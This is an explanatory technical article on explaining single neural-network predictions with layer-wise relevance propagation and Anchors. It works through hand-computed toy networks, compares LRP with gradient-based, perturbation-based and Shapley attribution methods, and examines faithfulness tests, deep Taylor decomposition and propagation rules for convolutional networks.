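# Layer-wise relevance propagation and Anchors: explaining single predictions of neural networks

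## What a local explanation is asked to show

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input, such as why an image classifier labelled a photograph "beagle" or why a lender's model turned down an applicant. It covers much less than a description of the whole model, which would have to hold for every input. Many local explanations are attributions, which assign each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its share in the output, while others are rules.

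*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produces attributions. LRP passes a neural network's output score backwards through the layers until each input feature has been assigned a share, so it needs access to the network's internals. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that produces rules and only needs to run the model. It alters the input many times, observes the predictions, and searches for a short if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same.

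### How a network turns an input into a score

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the sum. For a neuron j that receives the values xᵢ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

A common choice of g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), g(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. If g returned its input unchanged, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and a feature's share in the output would be its value times its weight. With ReLU, whether a neuron passes anything on depends on all its inputs together, so the effect of one word or pixel depends on the others, which causes most of the difficulty in explaining a prediction.

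The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 3 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 13 and 11. When the leading class's probability is already close to one, a larger difference barely changes it. Raising the difference from 4 to 6 moves the probability only from about 0.98 to just under 1, so a word that adds two points to the leading logit can seem unimportant if its effect is measured by the probability.

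Some methods explain a classifier's logits, and others explain its probabilities. Bach and colleagues started from the last linear layer of their digit classifiers, leaving out the softmax. LIME, a method described below, originally explained a probability. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), logits suit LIME's linear model better, but the resulting numbers then describe changes further removed from the model's final decision.

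### Three questions about one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate Anchors with the sentence "This movie is not bad", which their sentiment classifier labelled positive. A made-up network, small enough to compute by hand, shows why "which words did that?" has more than one answer. Let n be 1 if "not" is in the sentence and 0 if it isn't, let b do the same for "bad", and let the network ignore all other words. It has three ReLU neurons and no biases:

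h₁ = ReLU(n + b), h₂ = ReLU(n − 2b), h₃ = ReLU(b − 2n)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 3h₃

The label is positive when the score is above zero. When "not" and "bad" are both present, only h₁ is active and the score is 2. The score is −2 with "bad" alone, −1 with "not" alone, and 0 with neither.

LRP shows how the score divides among the inputs. The whole score of 2 comes through h₁, and "not" and "bad" contribute equally to h₁, so LRP assigns each word a relevance of 1. Relevance is LRP's term for the attribution it gives to a neuron or a feature. The two relevances add up to the score, a property called conservation.

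*What happens if a feature is removed?* Removing "not" lowers the score from 2 to −2, a fall of 4. Removing "bad" instead lowers it to −1, a fall of 3. These falls are called leave-one-out scores, and the method is also known as occlusion when the feature is a region of an image. They add up to 7, far more than the original score of 2, because the network responds to the two words as a pair. Removing either word loses the pair's effect, so that loss is counted in full for both words.

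A local explanation can show which features suffice to keep the prediction. Keeping only "not" or only "bad" is not enough, because the label turns negative whenever the other word drops out. Only the rule "the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad'" secures the positive label, so that rule is the anchor. An anchor does not assign weights to its features. A rule counts as an anchor if the model repeats its prediction with at least a chosen probability when the rule holds; Ribeiro and colleagues set this probability at 0.95.

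All three answers correctly describe the same small network, but a reader can mistake one for another. For example, LRP's +1 for "bad" might suggest that "bad" makes a review more positive, and a reader who believed this would wrongly expect the review to stay positive after deleting "not".

### What LRP and Anchors were meant to fix

Bach and colleagues studied image classifiers that returned a yes or no, although an expert would also want to know which parts of the picture contained the evidence. Earlier heatmaps often relied on partial derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. A derivative measures how a tiny change to a pixel would move the score, and Bach and colleagues objected that this has no direct relationship to the score itself. They wanted to break the score into a sum over pixels, f(x) ≈ Σ R, where each pixel's term R is positive if the pixel is evidence for the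 class and negative if it is evidence against it. They took a score of zero as the point at which the classifier is most uncertain.

LRP was defined as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. The main constraint is conservation, which requires total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. Several propagation rules, the formulas that divide a neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it, satisfy these constraints exactly or approximately. Different rules can give different heatmaps for the same prediction, so an LRP explanation needs to specify which rule was used.

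Anchors was designed to address a problem with LIME, which the same three researchers had published two years before. LIME gives each word a weight, but the weights hold only for sentences near the one being explained, and the explanation doesn't show how near a sentence has to be. In their example, a reader who learns that "not" pushed "This movie is not bad" towards positive may expect "not" to do the same in a sentence that calls a film "not good". An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, so the reader can predict the label when they hold and knows not to make a prediction otherwise.

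Anchors is a perturbation-based method, which means it changes the input, runs the model again, and draws its conclusion from how the output changes. Its guarantee therefore holds only for the perturbation distribution, the probability distribution from which it draws the changed inputs. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with similar ones of the same part of speech. For photographs, they pasted a second image over everything outside the rule, and they admit the results were "quite unrealistic".

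### Five other ways to score a feature

Both methods are closely related to others, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts by their assumptions, such as what they compare an input with and what they take a feature's absence to mean.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the score with respect to that feature. It takes one backward pass through the network. In the toy network the derivative is 1 for both words, because h₂ and h₃ are switched off at this input and small changes to the input do not switch them on. The result matches LRP's because LRP's basic rule and gradient times input are equivalent on ReLU networks without biases, which Sarpong and Commey list as a known result.

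**Integrated gradients** compares the input with a baseline, such as an input of all zeros. For each feature, it averages the derivative of the output along a straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. For "not bad" they are again 1 and 1, because the two words increase together along the line and neither appears alone.

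**Occlusion** replaces one feature or image patch with a neutral value and measures how much the output falls. Anyone can use it on any model, and it takes one extra run per replacement. It handles redundant features poorly, because if two words give the model the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing and both score zero.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, which switches off random subsets of words or image segments, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They depend on how quickly the weight falls with distance, which the user chooses. If all four versions of the toy sentence count equally, a linear fit to the score with an intercept gives 1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad".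 If almost all the weight is on the original and its nearest neighbours, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores, 4 and 3.

**SHAP**, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It measures how much the output changes when a given feature is added to those already present, and averages that change over every order in which the features could be added. "Not" changes the score by −1 if it comes first and by +4 if it comes second, which averages to 1.5. "Bad" changes it by −2 or +3, which averages to 0.5. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this scheme satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, one of which is that the attributions account for the whole output. An exact calculation has to go through every subset of features, so in practice users approximate it. They must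 also decide what stands in for an absent feature. The toy calculation used zero.

| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (basic rule) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients (baseline: neither word) | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 3 |
| LIME (all versions weighted equally) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP (absent words set to zero) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Anchors | in the rule | in the rule |

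With only two features, LIME under equal weighting happens to agree with SHAP. With more features the two generally part ways.

### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction and warn against confusing the two. Their example is a system that justifies each decision using a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote. The justifications may be convincing, but nothing ensures that they reflect the reasons for the decision.

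The difference matters legally. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these must be the reasons the model's decision was based on. An applicant given a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would try to fix the wrong thing.

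Comparing a heatmap with the outline of the object in the picture measures whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. Bach and colleagues chose not to make this comparison for handwritten digits, because blank paper can be evidence. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks strokes on its left side. A classifier might also recognise a bicycle by its rider, in which case a faithful heatmap should highlight the rider, even if that looks odd.

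The network also contains no list of its reasons to check an explanation against. In the toy example, every weight is visible, yet the methods still give different numbers because they use different definitions of "share". Inspecting the network can't settle which definition is correct. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed". That seems right about definitions, but some heatmaps are still worse than others. An attribution that gives high scores to pixels the network ignores is bad under any of these definitions, and an experiment can show this.

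### The removal test

The usual experiment, the removal test, deletes features in order of attributed importance and records how fast the output falls. Bach and colleagues tried it on digits by flipping pixels between black and white. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned it into a general procedure for photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the heatmap. Starting with the highest-ranked square, they overwrote the squares one at a time with random values and ran the classifier after each step. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They rated heatmaps by the average drop from the original score over all steps and images, where a larger drop means a better ranking.

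This order is called "most relevant first" (MoRF). The reverse order is "least relevant first" (LeRF), where a good heatmap keeps the score steady for as long as possible. Some researchers combine the two. *MambaLIFT* (2026), for instance, reports the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve.

The test uses only the order of the features, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same result as scores of 1.5 and 0.5. It also evaluates every method by the effect of removing features, which is what occlusion measures, even if the method was designed to measure something else. An anchor doesn't rank features, so the corresponding check is to draw new inputs that satisfy its rule and count how often the prediction stays the same.

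The two orders can also favour different explanations when the features ranked high and those ranked low carry overlapping information, as *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) explains. Suppose a classifier gives a film review 3 points if it contains "great" or "superb", with no bonus for both, and 1 point for "funny". A review with all three words scores 4. One explanation ranks "great" first and another ranks "funny" first. Deleting "great" leaves the score at 4, because "superb" is still there, while deleting "funny" lowers it to 3, so deletion favours the second explanation. Keeping only the top word favours the first, because "great" alone scores 3 and "funny" alone scores 1. Shanklin and colleagues prove the same reversal for two standard measures, comprehensiveness (the fall in score after deleting the chosen features) and sufficiency (the fall after keeping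 only those features).

Pixels removed from an image have to be replaced with something, and no pixel value means "nothing". Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box would hide a flower well enough but not a grey road or a koala. Random noise avoids that problem but creates pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange, not because evidence was lost. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of replacement changes which attribution method ranks best when the most important pixels are removed first.

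## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation step by step

LRP first runs the trained network as usual, from input to output, and stores the value of every neuron. It then passes a score backwards through the network once to complete the explanation. The number of passes does not depend on how many features the input has.

### The backward pass

The user first chooses which score to explain, normally the logit of the predicted class. That output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its score, and all other output neurons start at zero. The user can also start from another class's logit, for example to see how much evidence the network found for "cat" in a picture it labelled "dog".

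Now take any neuron j whose relevance Rⱼ is already known. During the forward pass, each neuron i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, its value times the connecting weight, to the sum zⱼ. The basic rule sends relevance back in the same proportions:

mᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Bach and colleagues call mᵢⱼ a message. Neuron i usually feeds several neurons, so its own relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from them:

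Rᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ

The same two steps then apply to the next layer down, until the relevance reaches the input features.

In a linear model, a feature's share of the output is its value times its weight, xᵢwᵢ, and layer-wise relevance propagation carries this product over to neural networks. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which would give each feature wᵢ² even if the input doesn't contain it. With xᵢwᵢ, a feature counts only if the input contains it and the model responds to it.

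The nonlinear function g does not appear in the rule, so the rule also works for functions that have no derivative. The function still affects the result because it sets the value xⱼ, and therefore the share that neuron j receives from the layer above.

Conservation takes two forms. The local form applies to a single neuron, which must pass on exactly what it received:

Σᵢ mᵢⱼ = Rⱼ

The global form applies to whole layers:

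f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σ R (over the input features)

Local conservation of relevance implies global conservation. Summing the messages between two layers by sender gives the upper layer's total relevance, and summing them by receiver gives the lower layer's total. Both sums contain the same messages, so the totals are equal.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases, and give it the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2:

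h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1

y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The output y starts with a relevance of 5. It received 2 · 3 = 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so h₁ has a relevance of 6 and h₂ has a relevance of −1. The table shows every message in the backward pass.

| Sender | Receiver | Contribution zᵢⱼ | Sender's sum zⱼ | Sender's relevance Rⱼ | Message mᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | h₁ | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
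| y | h₂ | −1 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| h₁ | x₁ | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| h₁ | x₂ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| h₂ | x₁ | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h₂ | x₂ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The relevance of x₁ is 2 − 2 = 0, and that of x₂ is 4 + 1 = 5. Each layer's total is 5, as conservation requires.

In the last row, h₂ has negative relevance but sends a positive message to x₂. The input x₂ lowers h₂ through a negative weight, and h₂ lowers the score, so x₂ contributes positively to the score through h₂.

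The network uses x₁, but x₁ gets zero relevance because its effect through h₁ cancels its effect through h₂. Setting x₁ to zero would still lower the score from 5 to 4, because h₂ would switch off before x₁ reached zero, ending the cancellation.

### Conservation permits many answers

The relevances in a heatmap can add up to the score and still misrepresent how each feature affected it. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier and a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute value of each feature's contribution. Suppose two features contribute 4 and −3, so that the score is 1. The rule gives them relevances of about 0.57 and 0.43, which add up to 1. But the second feature's positive relevance marks it as evidence for the class, even though it lowered the score.

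This rule always gives every feature the same sign as the output, so no feature can count as evidence against the class when the output is positive, or for it when the output is negative. Bach and colleagues consider that unrealistic for many classification problems. They prefer to use the contributions themselves, 4 and −3, and add an equal share of any bias to each.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two cruder examples: one method spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. In the worked network, these would produce relevances of 2.5 and 2.5, or 5 and 0. Both methods conserve relevance as well as the basic rule does, but neither uses the network's computations to divide the score.

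Further constraints do little to narrow the choice of rule. Bach and colleagues suggest that when a neuron's sum and relevance are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should not receive a smaller message. Splitting relevance evenly among each neuron's inputs still meets this condition, which allows equal messages. The basic rule therefore needs some justification besides conservation.

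### The basic rule as gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, published a short derivation of the basic rule's equivalence with gradient times input on ReLU networks. It becomes shorter still with one extra symbol. Let cⱼ = Rⱼ / xⱼ be a neuron's relevance per unit of its value. An active ReLU neuron has xⱼ = zⱼ, so its messages simplify:

mᵢⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · xⱼcⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼcⱼ

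The neuron's own value has cancelled. Adding up the messages that reach neuron i and dividing by xᵢ gives

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

where the sum covers only the active neurons, because a neuron with a value of zero receives no relevance and passes none on. This is the chain rule, the formula that software uses to compute derivatives backwards through a network. At the output, c = y / y = 1, which is the derivative of y with respect to itself. So c equals the derivative at every layer, and the relevance of an input is its value times the derivative of the score.

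In the worked network, c is 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. So c is 1 · 2 + 2 · (−1) = 0 for x₁ and 1 · 2 + (−0.5) · (−1) = 2.5 for x₂. Multiplying these values by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives relevances of 0 and 5 again.

This result is in tension with the original case for LRP, which was partly that derivatives have no direct relationship to the score. Multiplying them by the input creates one, because in a ReLU network without biases the products add up exactly to the output, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The basic rule therefore has this property too, along with the weaknesses of gradient times input.

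One weakness is that inactive neurons receive no relevance, because their derivative is zero, even when the prediction depends on their staying inactive. In the film review example, "not" and "bad" each scored only 1 because the neurons that lower the score when either word appears alone were inactive. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same problem in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with its value on a reference input, found both patterns. One sequence chosen by the developers of a rival method is weak evidence, but the toy film review example shows that the problem can occur.

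Multiplying by the input causes another difficulty. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) points out that an input of zero can never receive relevance. If a digit classifier codes blank paper as zero, the heatmap cannot show the missing strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Coding blank paper as −1 would let the heatmap show them, even if the first layer were adjusted to keep the network's predictions the same.

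For other nonlinear functions, LRP no longer equals gradient times input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The rule still equals the input times a kind of gradient, but with each neuron's slope g′(z) replaced by the ratio g(z) / z. For ReLU the two are the same. For the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function through zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 3 the function is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.01, but the ratio is about 0.33. A neuron near its maximum therefore passes back much more relevance under LRP than under gradient times input, which seems sensible for a strongly active neuron. The reformulation also makes LRP easy to program, because users only have to replace one derivative in standard software.

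### What biases and the stabiliser absorb

Biases break conservation. The sum zⱼ includes the bias bⱼ, but the bias is not an input feature, so its share of the relevance goes nowhere:

Σᵢ mᵢⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

If h₁ in the worked network has a bias of 1, its value rises to 4, the score rises to 7, and the relevance of h₁ becomes 8. Of this relevance, x₁ receives 2, x₂ receives 4, and the bias absorbs 2. The messages from h₂ are unchanged, so the inputs again end up with 0 and 5, and their total is 2 less than the score. With a bias of −1, the score is 3 and the inputs still get 0 and 5, so their total is 2 more than the score. In both cases, the inputs' relevance still matches gradient times input, but the total no longer matches the score.

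Srinivas and Fleuret show that the score of a ReLU network equals the sum of each input times the score's derivative with respect to it, plus the same sum over the biases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a numerical check in which this held to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a rounding error. The bias part can be large. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales neuron values using averages from training and acts as an additional bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

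To make the total match, a user can distribute the missing relevance among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues allow, in more than one way. With the bias of 1, splitting the missing 2 evenly gives relevances of 1 and 6. Leaving the bias out of the denominator divides the missing relevance in proportion to the contributions and gives about 0.67 and 6.33. Both pairs add up to 7, and in both, x₁ gains positive relevance that comes entirely from a constant in the network.

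The epsilon rule deals with a numerical problem. When a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the basic rule divides by it. Take a neuron with contributions of 5.01 and −5.00 and a relevance of 0.5. The sum is 0.01, so the messages are 250.5 and −250. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues add a small positive number ε to the denominator when zⱼ is positive or zero, and subtract it when zⱼ is negative:

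mᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to about 22.8 and −22.7. Their sum is 0.045, so the stabiliser has absorbed 91% of the relevance.

Ancona and colleagues show that the danger depends on the nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, a neuron with a tiny sum also has a tiny value and hence little relevance to divide, so the messages stay bounded. A sigmoid neuron has a value of 0.5 when its sum is zero, so it can hold substantial relevance when the rule divides by almost zero. In their experiments, the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid functions or with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and the relevance was concentrated on a few features. They suspect that the division causes this but do not prove it.

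A larger ε also changes how relevance divides among the inputs. Setting ε = 1 in the worked network, far more than anyone would need for stability, gives these results:

| | Relevance of h₁ | Relevance of h₂ | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Input total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 5 | −0.83 | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |

The stabiliser removes a larger fraction of the relevance from neurons with small sums. It removes half of what h₂ would pass on and a quarter of what h₁ would, so the two effects of x₁ no longer cancel. The equivalence with gradient times input is therefore exact only as ε approaches zero. Users often choose ε for the look of the heatmap as well as for stability, and this choice changes the explanation itself.

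### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose the basic rule because it mirrors the forward pass. Several of them soon conceded that the choice among possible rules had been "mainly heuristic", and Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a foundation.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. Montavon and colleagues choose a root point x̃, an input at which the function is zero, so that only the slope terms remain:

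f(x) ≈ Σ (∂f/∂x at x̃) · (x − x̃)

with one term for each feature. They illustrate the idea with a photograph of a building and a copy in which someone has blurred the building away. The difference between the two images contains only the building, and the slopes measure how strongly the classifier responds to each of its pixels.

Finding a root point for an entire network is slow and can fail. Bach and colleagues also noted that the nearest root may look identical to the original picture, so the difference between them would not explain the prediction. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below, chooses a root point for that function, and uses the terms of the expansion as messages.

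A single neuron has many roots, though. For example, a neuron with the same weights as h₂, ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), has a value of 1 at the input (1, 2), and we assume its relevance is also 1. Its value reaches zero all along the line 2x₁ = 0.5x₂, and each point on that line gives different messages.

| Root point | How to reach it from (1, 2) | Message to x₁ | Message to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Shrink both inputs to zero | 2 | −1 |
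| (0.53, 2.12) | Go to the nearest root | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 2) | Lower only the input with a positive weight | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | Raise only x₂ | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1. The first row uses the basic rule. Montavon and colleagues derive two other propagation rules from the second and third. They choose among roots partly by whether the input is possible, since ReLU outputs cannot be negative, but all four points here are possible. They also require every message to be positive or zero, which rules out the basic rule in this case. That requirement assumes the input contains no evidence against the class, which Ancona and colleagues argue was not true for the tasks they studied.

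Extending the method to deep networks requires another assumption, because a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it as well as on the layer below. Montavon and colleagues write the relevance as the neuron's value times a positive factor and treat the factor as constant. Samek and colleagues defend this by arguing that the factor depends only weakly on any one neuron, because two nested sums dilute each neuron's influence. The theory also requires biases to be zero or negative. For large ready-made networks with positive biases, Montavon and colleagues treat those biases as extra neurons that can receive relevance.

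Deep Taylor decomposition was tested on images showing a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9. The network learned to output 100 when a digit from the first group was present and 0 otherwise. The deep Taylor heatmaps had no negative values and added up to the output, whereas expanding the whole network around a nearby root lost a large fraction of the relevance. This confirms that the rules have the properties derived for them. It is weak evidence that the explanations are right, because spreading the output evenly over all pixels would have passed both checks. The heatmaps put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but so did those of the older methods in the comparison.

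### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that some LRP rules produce the same heatmap even after the network's last layer is randomised. A sound theory of relevance should have ruled this out, so in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) re-examined the derivation and found two main faults.

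The first concerns where the roots lie. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which its slopes stay the same. A first-order expansion is exact inside one region, but its error can be arbitrarily large outside it. Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the area in which a root may lie, and they point out that the propagation rules do not ensure that the roots stay inside that area.

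Sixt and Landgraf then checked a small network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights. For 1,000 inputs, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Every rule they tried produced some roots where the gradient differed, so those roots must lie in a different linear region from the input. Some roots gave the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points could not account for the score. A counterexample in an untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but it does not show how often the failure occurs in networks people use. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in those networks, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

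The second fault concerns how the roots change with the input. Suppose first that they stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the result then has the form

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature. Apart from the constant R(x̃), this is the gradient times the distance from a reference point. Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to provide something steadier than the gradient, and in this case it returns the gradient after a longer calculation.

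If the root instead moves with the input, as the nearest root does, the relevance of a neuron in an upper layer depends on the layer below it partly through the root's position. Expanding that relevance means differentiating it, so the next set of messages depends on how fast the root moves. The theory does not limit that speed, so a user could obtain any heatmap by choosing how the roots move, then cite the theory to justify it. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient".

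The theory behind LRP allows other rules just as readily as the published ones, which were chosen by convention and convenience. A defender of LRP could fairly reply that nobody designs roots to fake a heatmap, and that the published rules come from a few simple choices and avoid the troublesome term by treating the relevance factor as constant. But Sixt and Landgraf observe that the factor can be constant only while the roots stay in the input's linear region, and this condition failed in their experiment. By contrast, the conditions behind Shapley values are open to dispute but permit only one answer.

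### How much justification survives

These problems matter less for the basic rule, which never needed deep Taylor decomposition. On ReLU networks it exactly equals gradient times input, and anyone can check how much relevance the biases absorb. If the network has no biases, the Taylor argument also works for the basic rule. Shrinking the input towards zero then keeps the same neurons active, so the origin lies on the edge of the input's linear region and is a valid root.

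That argument fails when there are biases, even if they are all negative, as the theory requires. Sixt and Landgraf give the counterexample of a layer whose biases are all −1. Its output and gradient are both zero at the origin, so an expansion from there assigns no relevance to anything. The identity still holds in such a network, but it only shows that the relevances equal value times slope, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

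The other rules lose more, and for them deep Taylor decomposition now looks like a way to construct rules and state their assumptions. Some recent work uses it that way. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) names the root point and the treatment of the bias as its two central design choices. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) lets the user adjust the position of the reference point. The web page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* from Fraunhofer HHI, one of the institutes that developed the method, still describes a theoretical justification rooted in Taylor decomposition. That description is historically accurate, but the justification does not guarantee that the heatmaps are correct.

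*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) considers all the ways of sending relevance backwards that conserve it at every neuron, and selects the one closest to a given reference flow, as measured by relative entropy. Unlike deep Taylor decomposition, this has a unique solution once the reference is fixed. But each propagation rule corresponds to a choice of reference, so two users with different references will still get different heatmaps for the same prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the selection of a rule for each layer as a design choice that the user should justify. Because the available theory doesn't determine which rule to use, the user has to justify the choice by how the rules behave on the network in question.

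## Choosing propagation rules for convolutional networks

A convolutional network processes an image in layers whose neurons each receive only a small patch of the layer below. The same small set of weights, called a filter, is applied to every patch. Pooling layers between these layers shrink the grid of values by replacing each block with its largest or average value. One or more fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the values from the layer below, then produce the logits.

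LRP treats a convolutional neuron as an ordinary neuron with fewer inputs. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so the usual rules apply. For max pooling, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) describes a simple scheme that gives all the relevance to the input with the largest value.

### Why depth makes the basic rule noisy

On ReLU networks the basic rule gives gradient times input, so its heatmaps are unstable when the gradient is. In a deep network, a slight change to the image switches many neurons on or off, and each switch changes the gradient. As a result, the gradient differs sharply between nearly identical images. This effect, called gradient shattering, leaves the heatmap speckled with positive and negative pixels.

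The speckle builds up because the basic rule can send large messages of opposite sign. If a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4 and a relevance of 1, the rule sends messages of 5 and −4, so the neuron receives one unit of relevance and passes on nine, ignoring signs. If this happens in layer after layer, each pixel's relevance is what remains after large numbers nearly cancel, and a small change in any of them can flip the sign of the pixel's relevance.

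### The gamma and alpha-beta rules

The gamma rule enlarges the positive weights before it divides the relevance:

mᵢⱼ = xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the user chooses γ ≥ 0. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule. With γ = 1, the contribution of 5 doubles to 10, so the neuron passes back relevance of 10/6 = 1.67 and −4/6 = −0.67.

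The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

mᵢⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution. Each fraction adds up to one over the inputs, so the condition α − β = 1 conserves relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the same neuron sends 2 and −1. It would send the same amounts if its contributions were 5 and −4.99, whereas the basic rule would send 500 and −499.

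Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only the positive contributions. For non-negative inputs, the gamma rule approaches this positive-only rule as γ grows. Montavon and colleagues derived the positive-only rule from deep Taylor decomposition, using the root reached by lowering only the inputs with positive weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the rule is also identical to the separately published Excitation Backprop. The sign convention for β varies. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) requires α + β = 1, so its β is −1 when α is 2.

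*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. A likely reason is that a neuron never sends out more relevance than it receives under the positive-only rule, but can send out three units for each one it receives when β = 1, so large values can build up over many layers.

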